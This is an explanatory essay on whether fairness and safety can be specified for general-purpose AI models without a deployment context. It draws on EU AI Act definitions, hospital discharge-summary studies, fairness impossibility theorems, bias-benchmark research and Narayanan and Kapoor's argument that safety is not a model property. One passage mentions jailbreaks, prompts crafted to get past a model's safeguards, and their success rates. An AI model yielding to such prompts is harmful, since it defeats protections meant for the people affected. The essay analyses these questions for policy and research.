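# Context-specific and general-purpose AI systems: specifying and assuring properties for a deployment

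## Models, systems and deployment contexts

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The language models behind chat assistants are a familiar example. A context-specific AI system is a product that its makers design, limit and test for one stated use, such as reading mammograms in a screening programme. It may contain a general-purpose model. Developers, buyers and regulators apply the words "fair", "safe" and "transparent" to both, but engineers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether those words have a definite meaning for a model that nobody has yet put to a particular use. The answer affects what a seller can honestly promise and what a regulator can check.

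For a long time the problem hardly arose, because developers chose a model's use before building it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes this older method: developers start from a task, collect examples with known right answers, train a model to reproduce those answers, and test it on examples they held back. A model that predicts loan defaults can therefore be judged by how well its predictions match known outcomes. General-purpose models are trained by self-supervision, in which the training data supply the answers. A language model, for instance, learns to fill in missing words in a line of text. What it learns is also useful for translating, coding and summarising, even if the developer had none of these tasks in mind.

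### One model in three settings

GPT-4o, for example, is a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model is a very large set of numbers used to compute an output from an input. Most of its users reached it through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, which combines the model with a chat window, standing instructions and filters. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, meaning a product that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes.

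Now suppose a company builds a job-application screener on the same model. The software gives the model a job description and each CV to score, then shows a recruiter the twenty highest-scoring applicants. The model's parameters are the same, but a tendency that hardly matters in a chat, such as a slight bias toward a certain writing style, could now keep people from getting interviews.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool at the University Medical Centre Groningen, a Dutch academic hospital. The tool drafts the report that the hospital sends to a patient's other doctors after a stay. Epic Systems, which supplies the hospital's record software, chose GPT-4o, wrote one standard prompt for all cases, and set the tool to draw only on the patient's record. The hospital could not replace the model.

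The model here is GPT-4o and the system is Epic's tool. A deployment is the use of that tool by certain people under certain arrangements, and the Groningen paper describes two. For the study, the researchers switched off editing and had clinicians rate the text as generated. In routine use, doctors must review and edit every draft. Both deployments use the same model and tool, but only routine use gives a doctor the chance to correct a wrong diagnosis in a draft before it reaches the patient. Applying the study's ratings to routine care therefore requires an assumption about how carefully busy doctors read.

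### The parts of a deployment context

It helps to break "context" into six parts. The table fills them in for the three settings; the screener is the imagined one above.

| Part | Chat assistant | Job-application screener | Discharge-summary tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whatever the user types | Rank applicants for one vacancy | Summarise one hospital stay from the record |
| Users | Anyone with an account | Recruiters | Hospital doctors |
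| Affected people | The user and anybody the answer concerns | Applicants, who may not know of the tool | Patients and the doctors who treat them next |
| Surroundings | Home, school or office, in many languages | A hiring process under employment law | A hospital record system, with text in Dutch |
| Stakes | Anything from trivial to grave | A job | A missed diagnosis or follow-up |
| Surrounding safeguards | The provider's filters and usage rules | A second look by a recruiter, if the employer requires one | A doctor's compulsory review |

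The chat assistant's column contains almost no information because the product is "general-purpose", which roughly means that the provider leaves each user to supply the context.

Safeguards that suit one deployment do not always suit another. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, built a similar tool on GPT-4 with records from Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The default content filter, though sensible for a tool used by the general public, kept blocking prompts that contained language it classified as violent, presumably because hospital notes describe injuries and assaults. The team had to set up a custom filter configuration.

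*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply on contact and put great effort into making its control software reliable. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone starts work on it and switch it back on from a safe distance.

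The same robot is used in the factory and the care home, but the safeguard for each setting would do little good in the other. A maintenance procedure does not protect a resident who stumbles against the robot's arm. A force limit low enough for a ninety-year-old might leave the robot unable to lift the loads the factory bought it for. A manufacturer that does not know where the robot will be used can list its features but can hardly say whether it is safe.

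### The terms in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, gives these distinctions legal force. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models that are in research, development or prototyping and not yet on the market. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else.

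A model alone does not count as a system. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a passage of the Act's preamble on ai-act-law.eu, gives a user interface as an example of what a developer must add to a model to make it a system. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need no separate category under this scheme. The European Commission treats an agent as a system because it typically combines a general-purpose model with some form of interface.

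The law blog post Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the lack of a definition for "significant generality". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines offers a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. According to the law firm commentary Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a very large model for weather forecasting would probably not qualify, nor would one that only transcribes speech or sharpens images.

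The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but a person who uses one for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. In Groningen, OpenAI is the provider of the model, Epic is the provider of the tool and the hospital is the deployer. One organisation can hold several roles. If the London hospitals used their home-built tool on the wards, they would be both provider and deployer. A parent who asks a chat assistant about a child's rash is neither, so the most general systems may have no deployer whose job is to think through the context.

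The EU's AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament research service, 2025, *AI Act*). The Commission's 2021 proposal was based on intended purpose, meaning the use a provider says a system is for, although GPT-3, a language model with no such purpose, had been out since June 2020 (Boine and Rolnick, 2023, *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*). Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI late in the process, after ChatGPT was released. Amendments in July 2026 left the definitions above unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026).

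### A range with two scales

AI systems range from general-purpose to context-specific, and for most products the model and the product built around it need to be placed on that range separately. Wang and colleagues hold that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even after a developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular task). That is a fair rule for the model, which keeps most of its other abilities, but it does not determine how narrow the finished product is.

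An open chat assistant is at the general end of both scales. A driverless taxi is near the specific end of the product scale because its operator restricts it to certain streets, speeds and weather, conditions that engineers call its operational design domain. Its models have usually learned little besides driving, but McDermid and colleagues mention self-driving vehicles among the products that developers could derive from general-purpose models. A taxi built that way would be just as specific a product.

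A legal research tool built on a general model is harder to classify. It is described as a narrow product that searches case law and drafts answers for lawyers, but unless the provider has blocked other requests, it may well also write a wedding speech. The test in the European Commission's *Recital 100* is whether a system, because of the model inside it, has the capability to serve a variety of purposes. The legal tool could meet that test and count as a general-purpose system despite its narrow description. Two products with the same description can therefore differ widely in how general they are, depending on which uses the builder has blocked.

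Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Because this task is narrow, the model would probably not count as general-purpose on the Commission's approach, but its deployment contexts vary widely. A student may use a predicted shape in an essay, and a drug company may use one to decide which compound to develop. An error that is harmless in the essay could waste years of work at the company. A narrow task fixes one of the six parts of a context and leaves the other five to whoever uses the model, so "task-specific", the usual opposite of "general-purpose", is a weaker description than "context-specific".

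### Specification and assurance

A specification states what a system must do or avoid, precisely enough that someone could find that the system has failed to meet it. For example, "Every summary lists each medicine the patient should take at home, at the dose in the record" is a specification for the discharge tool, since a single summary with a missing medicine violates it. "The discharge tool is safe" is too vague to be one. Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system meets its specification in use. A team that has written a good specification but tested nothing has no assurance. Test results don't provide assurance either if there is no specification to judge them against.

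The second situation is common because measuring a property does not settle how much of it is enough. In the Groningen study, both reviewers trusted the machine's summary in 249 of 292 cases (85.3%), and Mehri and colleagues counted 9 summaries (3.1%) as rejected. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' own summaries. But the study set no share of trusted summaries that the tool had to reach, so these figures cannot show whether it passed or failed. A rate of 85% might be plenty for drafts that a doctor must correct, but it looks poor for letters that go out unread.

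In the London study, the pass rate depended on the context. Carenzo and colleagues asked doctors whether they would sign their name to each generated summary. Of nine test cases, the doctors would have signed three unchanged and five more after minor changes, and they refused one. The tool therefore succeeded in three or eight of the nine cases, depending on whether the hospital lets doctors edit. Nine cases are far too few to estimate either rate well. The team had added the "minor changes" answer partway through development, reasoning that a tool in practice would allow small edits, so the measure itself came to include an assumption about the context.

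McDermid and colleagues raise the same difficulty about jailbreaks, prompts that users craft to get past a model's safeguards. Tests of general-purpose models have found success rates in the tens of percent, while safety engineers in other fields may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. They add that whether this apparently enormous gap is unacceptable depends on the context of use, which developers' safety frameworks for such models largely leave out.

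### Three versions of the question

When a provider calls a model safe, fair or transparent before anyone has chosen a use for it, critics can raise three objections that are easily confused but have different remedies. The claim may be meaningless until someone specifies a context. It may be meaningful but impossible to guarantee, which calls for weaker wording or a second line of defence. Or it may be meaningful and possible to establish but expensive to check, which calls for a budget. Different objections may apply to fairness, safety and transparency.

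To call "the model is safe" meaningless is to treat it like "the ladder is long enough". Measuring the ladder more exactly will not help, because the missing fact is the height of the wall. The robot seems to be such a case. Wang and colleagues come close to the same view of AI models when they write that concrete harms would appear only in the combination of a model and its application. Their wording also allows a milder reading, that a model has harmful tendencies which evaluators cannot properly see until somebody uses the model.

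Other claims are definite even when no deployment is specified. An example is "This model will never give anyone working instructions for making a nerve agent", which a single transcript of it doing so would refute. Such a claim is hard to show to be true because no developer can try every prompt. Wang and colleagues also point out that later changes, through fine-tuning or new instructions, can make the same model behave very differently even on what seems to be the same task.

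McDermid and colleagues use a flat electric motor for cars to show how much work it can take to analyse a component without knowing where it will be used. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicles, lets engineers analyse such a part without knowing which car it will go into. One of the authors advised on the motor and found this difficult. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the back axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one motor or two. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one actual design, but they could at least list them all. This approach may be impossible to complete for a language model, because nobody can list all its uses and customers keep inventing new ones after its release.

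## Can fairness be specified without a context?

Computer scientists usually define fairness with group fairness measures, which require some rate, such as the share of applicants a system selects, to be equal across groups. Each measure is precise enough to serve as a specification, because anyone with the figures can check whether the rates match. But the figures describe decisions about particular people, and a general-purpose model has produced no such decisions before it is deployed.

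### Three group fairness measures

Suppose that the job-application screener simply selects or rejects each applicant. Let S = 1 mean that it selects an applicant, Q = 1 that the applicant is in fact qualified, and G the applicant's group, A or B. The expression P(S=1 | G=A) is then the share of group A that the screener selects. Three measures are especially common:

- Demographic parity: the screener selects the same share of each group. P(S=1 | G=A) = P(S=1 | G=B).
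- Equalised odds: it selects the same share of the qualified applicants in each group, and the same share of the unqualified ones. P(S=1 | Q=q, G=A) = P(S=1 | Q=q, G=B), for q = 1 and for q = 0.
- Calibration, here in the form of equal precision: the same share of the selected applicants in each group is qualified. P(Q=1 | S=1, G=A) = P(Q=1 | S=1, G=B).

Suppose the screener selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in every group. For one vacancy, half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified.

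| For every 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| All selected | 50 | 32 |
| Precision (share of those selected who are qualified) | 80% | 50% |

The screener satisfies equalised odds because it selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. It fails demographic parity, with selection rates of 50% and 32%, and equal precision, with 80% and 50%. If the employer then uses it for another vacancy, where half of each group is qualified, it selects 50% of each group with a precision of 80%, so it satisfies all three measures. An auditor who checks for demographic parity would therefore fail the same software on the first vacancy and pass it on the second.

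If a share p of a group is qualified, the screener selects 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of that group, and its precision is 0.8p divided by that sum. Both results depend on p, which is a fact about the applicants. The claim "This screener satisfies demographic parity" is therefore incomplete without information about the applicants, which studying the screener can't supply. The employer also has to define "qualified" for the particular job, since a definition that suits a night porter won't suit an accountant.

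### Why the measures conflict

An engineer might hope to repair the screener for the first vacancy. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that shows what the repair would cost:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants that the screener selects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants that it rejects. To raise group B's precision to 80% while still selecting 80% of its qualified applicants, the screener could select only 5% of the group's unqualified applicants (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8). It would still select 20% of group A's unqualified applicants, so equalised odds would fail. The gap in selection rates would also grow, to 50% for group A and 20% for group B. If the screener instead had to select 50% of each group,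 it would select 34 of group B's 80 unqualified applicants, and the group's precision would drop to 32%.

This arithmetic explains a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which makes the score, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ this much, a high-risk label that is equally accurate for both groups must produce unequal error rates.

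Which error matters more depends on what a court does with the score. If a high score leads to a longer sentence, a false alarm harms the defendant. Some American risk scores are instead used to direct help to people at high risk, so a false alarm gives someone support they did not need. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", also thinks demographic parity suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

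Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability, for example of having a disease. They considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people in that group with a score of 0.3 have the disease. The average score of people who have the disease must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not have it.

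The proof takes a little algebra. Let x be the average score of people with the disease and y the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to the share p of the group that has the disease, so px + (1 − p)y = p. If p differs between the groups, the same x and y must satisfy this equation for both values of p. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the system never errs or the groups have equal rates of disease. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates, and that the result also applies to human judges.

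A provider therefore cannot promise that a model will satisfy every fairness measure in every use. It could promise to satisfy a single measure, but that would set the same standard for courts, hospitals and employers, which have good reasons to choose different ones.

### The argument that no language model can be fair

These theorems concern conflicts between measures within one task. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy even one non-trivial measure across its uses. They gave several supporting premises, which differ a good deal in strength.

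They begin with the idea that a system is fair if it never sees sensitive attributes such as gender. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but nobody can delete gender, origin or religion from the text that trains a language model. Suppose a story explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she came from Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" would remove the hint that she went to Brazil and could speak the language there. Language models can also guess a writer's age, sex and location from ordinary Reddit posts. Sensitive attributes therefore can't be kept from a language model, but this rules out only one approach to fairness, and not a very good one. When couples complained that Apple's credit card gave wives much lower limits than their husbands, the bank behind it answered that it did not use gender in its decisions, which does not explain the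 different limits. None of the three group measures requires hiding people's group membership from the system.

Fairness to the people who produce content raises a different problem. If someone asks a chat assistant for coffee shops in San Francisco, one can ask whether each shop gets a fair share of the recommendations. If someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the assistant may combine material from many websites without sending readers to any of them, so there is no exposure to share fairly. Anthis and colleagues conclude that the older standard of fair exposure can become obsolete, but whether it does depends on the product, since developers can choose whether an assistant links to its sources.

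The argument about populations is a stronger objection to general claims. A court system can check a risk score against the defendants in its own district. A language model's training text is not a list of people with known outcomes, so it provides no population on which to compute the rates. This is a good reason to reject "the model satisfies equalised odds" as a claim about the model alone. The objection no longer applies once a court or an employer uses the model, because the defendants or applicants are then the population.

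Different uses also call for different treatment of the same attribute. A lender may want to exclude gender from its decisions. Someone writing an email about a dispute at work may need the model to understand how gender affected it, and a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. A developer who removed every attribute that could be sensitive in some use would leave the model with little useful information. Anthis and colleagues made the engineering judgement that, with the methods of the time, it was infeasible to alter a model's parameters precisely enough to make it forget gender only for loans. This assumes the correction has to happen inside the model, but a lender can also withhold information from the model, instruct it, or adjust its decisions afterwards.

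Another premise is that a system made of fair parts can be unfair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves this for a different kind of fairness, individual fairness, which requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Even this definition therefore requires somebody to name a task. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally suited to a job, and a website has room to show each of them one advert. An employer bids to show its job advert to each of them half the time. A grocery firm, which outbids the employer whenever both bid, bids for Ana 80% of the time and for Ben 20%, because Ana buys more groceries. Ana then sees the job advert 10% of the time and Ben 40%, although each advertiser's bidding is fair for its own task.

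The website could fix this by tossing a coin to decide which advertiser may bid. Ana and Ben would then each see the job advert 25% of the time. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this kind of repair works in general, and that a careful designer can build a fair system from parts that seem unfair. Their work implies that a fairness certificate for a language model would not carry over to the products that contain it, but also that a product can still be fair if its model is biased.

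The most mathematical support comes from *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021), which studies attempts to recode data about people so that any decision someone later makes from the data will be fair. It proves that any rule that does not give everyone the same answer will badly fail demographic parity for some population. For example, if a pool contains only members of group A whom the rule accepts and members of group B whom it rejects, the gap in selection rates is 100 percentage points. The paper proves a similar result for equalised odds, which covers all such rules except those that are always right or always wrong. The screener's steady rates of 80% and 20% were therefore an assumption about its applicants. They would change if, say, the qualified people in group B had unusual careers that the screener misread.

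A second task makes fairness harder to guarantee, even if the people stay the same. Lechner and colleagues showed that if two tasks have different right answers, no recoding can both allow perfect accuracy on each task and guarantee that every possible decision rule satisfies equalised odds, unless the groups succeed at equal rates in both tasks.

These proofs cover every conceivable population, though, and any employer hires from only some of them. Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer who knows the population can achieve demographic parity. *Fair Representation* (2021) reports a recoding that guarantees approximate group fairness for tasks unknown in advance. Lechner and colleagues attribute such positive findings in most or all earlier work to designers having access to the population on which they were judging fairness. A provider could avoid the problem by promising equal selection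 rates for applicant pools within stated limits, but those limits would themselves describe the context.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their claims were "not developed mathematically". They add that someone may invent measures better suited to general-purpose systems, and that they don't know how far a model can partly satisfy the existing ones. So "Impossibility" is too strong a word for the title. They give good reasons to think that a group fairness measure is undefined for a model until someone specifies the people, the groups and the correct outcomes. Their argument that nobody could make a model fair in each of its uses, one at a time, is much weaker.

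### Tests that supply their own people

Some tests work without a known population because the tester makes up the people. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation for fictitious people. It described Kelly as "warm and amiable" and Joseph as a "natural leader and role model". A tester can do the same with CVs, changing only the name and comparing the scores. "The model gives the same score to any two CVs that differ only in the name" is a definite claim, and a single pair of CVs can refute it before any employer buys the product.

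Name swaps therefore show that some claims about bias make sense for a model on its own. They are also easy to run, which helps explain their popularity. But a buyer needs to know whether the results hold for their own task, and whether identical treatment is the right standard for it.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether results from what they call "trick tests", short artificial prompts designed to elicit bias, carry over to three tasks that people actually give to language models. (Lum and Anthis also wrote the impossibility paper, so the two papers are not independent.) One trick test used sentences about a physician and a secretary and checked whether the model was better at working out whom "he" or "she" meant when the answer fitted the stereotype. Another measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow "accountant is".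 For the realistic tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary user for product designers, and a short passage for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts for each of 40 occupations in each task.

They applied the same three measures to both kinds of test: how far the model favoured men overall, how far it departed from an even split, and how closely it followed stereotypes. Of three sizes of Llama 2, a model from Meta, the middle one looked least biased on every trick test. It was least biased in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks, fewer than the three expected on average from picking a size at random. Four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM gave similar results. Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories is weak evidence of a good result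 on user profiles.

Lum and colleagues tested only one kind of bias, using prompts they wrote themselves, on models that are now several generations old. Nine comparisons among three models are also too few to distinguish a weak relationship from none. Still, anyone who uses one bias score to sell a model for many uses needs evidence that the score carries over to those uses, and this study found none.

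*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's score on a bias test can depend on the format of the questions. The researchers gave two established sets of bias questions to 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 22 formats, and ran each format five times. The formats differed only in how the answer choices were laid out and whether the model had to give its answer before or after its reasons. In the typical case, format accounted for between 55% and 90% of the variation in a model's score, depending on the measure, and random variation between runs accounted for the rest. For one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, bias about physical appearance ranged from almost zero to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. That range is not enormous, but the models' scores were close enough together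 that a change of format could move a model from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

The same researchers also found more stable behaviour. They paired two copies of the same model in conversation, told one that it was, for example, a Black physician, and recorded how often each gave way when they disagreed. Across eight models and 8 million transcripts, some patterns appeared on all three sets of questions. Certain models, mostly from the Ministral and Qwen families, gave way less often when assigned the identity of a Black, older or female person than when assigned that of a white, young or male one. This supports the view that a model can have tendencies that do not depend on one particular test. But Tang and colleagues used a single answer format throughout, and refusing to give way in a staged debate is quite different from harming a job applicant.

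Other studies asked the same underlying question in different settings. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that all 13 models tested stereotyped more when the prompt mentioned 1990 than when it mentioned 2030. Changing the stated audience hardly affected some models but moved others by 13 percentage points. The paper recommends choosing a model that is insensitive to whatever will vary in the deployment, which a buyer can do only after working out what will vary. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models' preferences between countries changed with the writing task, such as a news article or a video script, but their ranking of 50 outcomes from different areas of life stayed mostly stable. According to *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), context does not always just raise or lower one underlying bias, and a substantial fraction of cases may need a separate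 test for each context.

Together, these studies offer little support for using a single bias score and fairly good support for testing the model in its intended task. The evidence for a particular deployment should also address whether such tests predict results with real users.

### When identical treatment is wrong

A name-swap test also relies on the standard that the answer should not change with the group. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that this standard is often wrong. For example, American law lets a synagogue consider religion when it hires a director to plan its policies. A clothing shop that bans headgear may have to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap, so a model that treats the two identically gives the wrong legal answer.

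The researchers reviewed 37 earlier sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They then built eight sets of their own, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions, the right answer is to distinguish between the groups, and in the other half it is to treat them alike. The difference awareness score is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. The contextual awareness score falls when a model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike.

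Two of the ten models tested, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, looked almost perfectly fair on popular older tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models were better at telling the two kinds of question apart but no better at recognising real differences. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. A model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation and then, after an instruction to be fair, say that neither sex was.

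How much this proves depends on the question. Four of the eight sets concern facts, such as the law or the make-up of an occupation, so a model that denies a real difference is mistaken. The other four concern values. For example, one question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and the answer marked correct is yes. People who oppose affirmative action would disagree. Wang, Phan and colleagues recognise this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their own task and values instead of averaging all eight. Half of the sets are also specific to the United States. A provider could publish all eight scores, but each buyer would still have to decide which ones matter to it.

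### Telling the model which standard applies

Anthis and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Language models follow instructions in ordinary language, so even if the right fairness standard varies by context, a model might eventually be able to follow a general instruction to apply whichever standard fits. The researchers also warn that a model supervising fairness could reinforce its own blind spots.

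Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested a simple version of the idea on the four sets of questions about values. They asked ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group membership should matter in each case before answering the question. This two-step method gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, and it usually beat both a plain instruction to avoid bias and an explanation of the two principles. The researchers conclude that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier.

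However, this score counts only the questions where distinguishing between groups is correct, so a model can raise it by always distinguishing, as some models nearly did. Half of the cases called for equal treatment, but Llama-3-8B treated group membership as relevant in at least 98% of cases in every set. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 97% of the cases about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation, when the correct figure for both was 50%.

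Zhang and colleagues also skipped the first step and told the models which principle applied, as an employer might in its standing instructions. On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, the models gave better answers when told the right principle than when told the wrong one. On the other two sets, which concern stereotyped assumptions and offensive statements, it made little difference which principle they were given. So a model that has been told the right standard may not apply it, depending on the subject.

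Even with complete success, fairness would depend on context, which somebody would have to supply or let the model guess. But providers could then promise that the model follows instructions that state which groups to treat alike and for what decision. Testers could check that claim across many sample tasks without knowing who will use the model.

### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini varied the race and sex of people in its pictures even when they asked for a particular historical setting. Anthis and colleagues recount that it did this for soldiers and political figures from periods when almost all of them were men of European descent. Wang, Phan and colleagues open their paper with the best-known example, in which Gemini depicted Nazis as racially diverse.

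When a user asks for a picture of "a doctor", varied pictures are a reasonable default, because a hundred pictures of white men would suggest that other people do not become doctors. Even when variety is appropriate, it is unclear how much to show. Pictures of a chief executive could show men and women equally often, or in the proportions found in the user's own country. If the user asks for German soldiers in 1943, the same variety makes the pictures historically false. A rule that works for one request can therefore fail on the next, even within the same product and for the same user.

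A developer can write many of the conditions for fairness in image generation before knowing the customer. The failed requests themselves contained most of the necessary context. Google's mistake was to apply a rule without conditions. It could have specified that pictures of a real historical group must match the historical record and that pictures of unspecified people should vary. One picture of a Black Wehrmacht officer would then count as evidence of a violation, whoever had asked for it.

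A rule of this kind has to cover the whole product. Gemini's pictures depended on how the system turned a written request into an image, so a test of the language model's written answers might have revealed nothing wrong. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders had trouble finding out how the system turned requests into images.

Even a careful rule would leave some requests undecided. A textbook publisher and a theatre company might both ask for a picture of America's founding fathers signing the Declaration of Independence. The publisher needs a picture of the men who were there, while the theatre may be planning a production with a mixed cast. If the two prompts are identical, the developer can only choose a default and let the user override it.

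## Is safety a property of the model or of its use?

A fairness measure compares groups of people, so nobody can compute one for a model that has not yet made decisions about anyone. Safety seems to depend less on deployment. Before releasing a model, developers pay experts to attack it (red teaming) and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that such work cannot settle whether a model is safe because, with a few exceptions, the question has no meaning until someone specifies a context.

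### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, begin by arguing that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on what people do with it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The text may mention only an urgent deadline and a link, as many honest emails do, and the malicious part is the page that the link opens.

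The next premise is that the model often lacks the information needed to tell the two cases apart. A criminal who wants a persuasive email has no reason to show the model the dangerous web page. A student who asks for an essay doesn't have to mention that it is homework.

A model cannot treat honest and dishonest users differently when their requests are identical. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an email about a deadline in the same words, and one of them is a criminal. A model that refuses stops the criminal but also turns away 999 honest users, while a model that complies helps all 1,000. Refusing at random would turn away honest and dishonest users at the same rate. Better training cannot improve on these choices, because the request contains nothing that distinguishes the criminal.

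Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses defend against phishing equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email. The same approach applies to disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts did about 50 times more to increase vaccine hesitancy than false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask a completely honest model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards.

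Their biological example is less convincing today. They argued that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. But that argument depends on how much models added in early 2024, which can change as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards against help with biological and other weapons as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether the model had passed its threshold for requiring them.

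A more durable point in the example is that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general. But a model may see more than one question, and someone who asks how to grow a virus, then how to make it spread more easily, and then how to disperse it in a building has supplied a good deal of context. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They note that an account with hundreds of requests reveals more than any single request, so misuse is easier to detect afterwards than to refuse at the time. An Anthropic official made the same point to CyberScoop about hacking, where "a single prompt might be malicious, might be ethical", so the company's investigators look at many prompts and answers together. A careful attacker can still spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

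The essay's title is also broader than its argument, which mainly concerns misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and that studying the model makes sense when the concern is wrong legal or medical advice. Even for misuse, they list two exceptions: sexual images of children, which are unacceptable whatever anyone does with them, and memorised copyrighted text.

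They originally also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nudity. That turns away some legitimate users, but does much less harm than refusing to write emails. They repeated the main argument in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which places the primary defences against misuse outside the model.

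### "Safe" as a relation

Let Safe(m, c) mean that model m poses an acceptably low risk in deployment context c. "Safe" then needs two terms, as "taller than" does, so "m is safe" is incomplete. A provider can complete it by specifying a set of contexts C and claiming that Safe(m, c) holds for every c in C.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If people asked which film to watch, the mistakes would lead to at most 200 dull evenings. If nurses asked about drug doses, the mistakes could injure patients, and how many would depend on the safeguards. All 200 wrong doses could reach patients if nobody checked them, but only ten would get through if pharmacists caught 95%. The error rate is 2% in each case, but a rate that is acceptable in a film app could be intolerable on a ward. The error rate can also change with the questions, since the same model might get 2% of film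 questions wrong and 6% of dose questions.

The safety claim then depends on which uses C includes. If C includes every possible use, it includes use by criminals, and any model capable enough to be useful will fail in some of those cases. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build "a computer that can't be used for bad things". If C contains a single deployment, the claim is about that deployment rather than the model itself.

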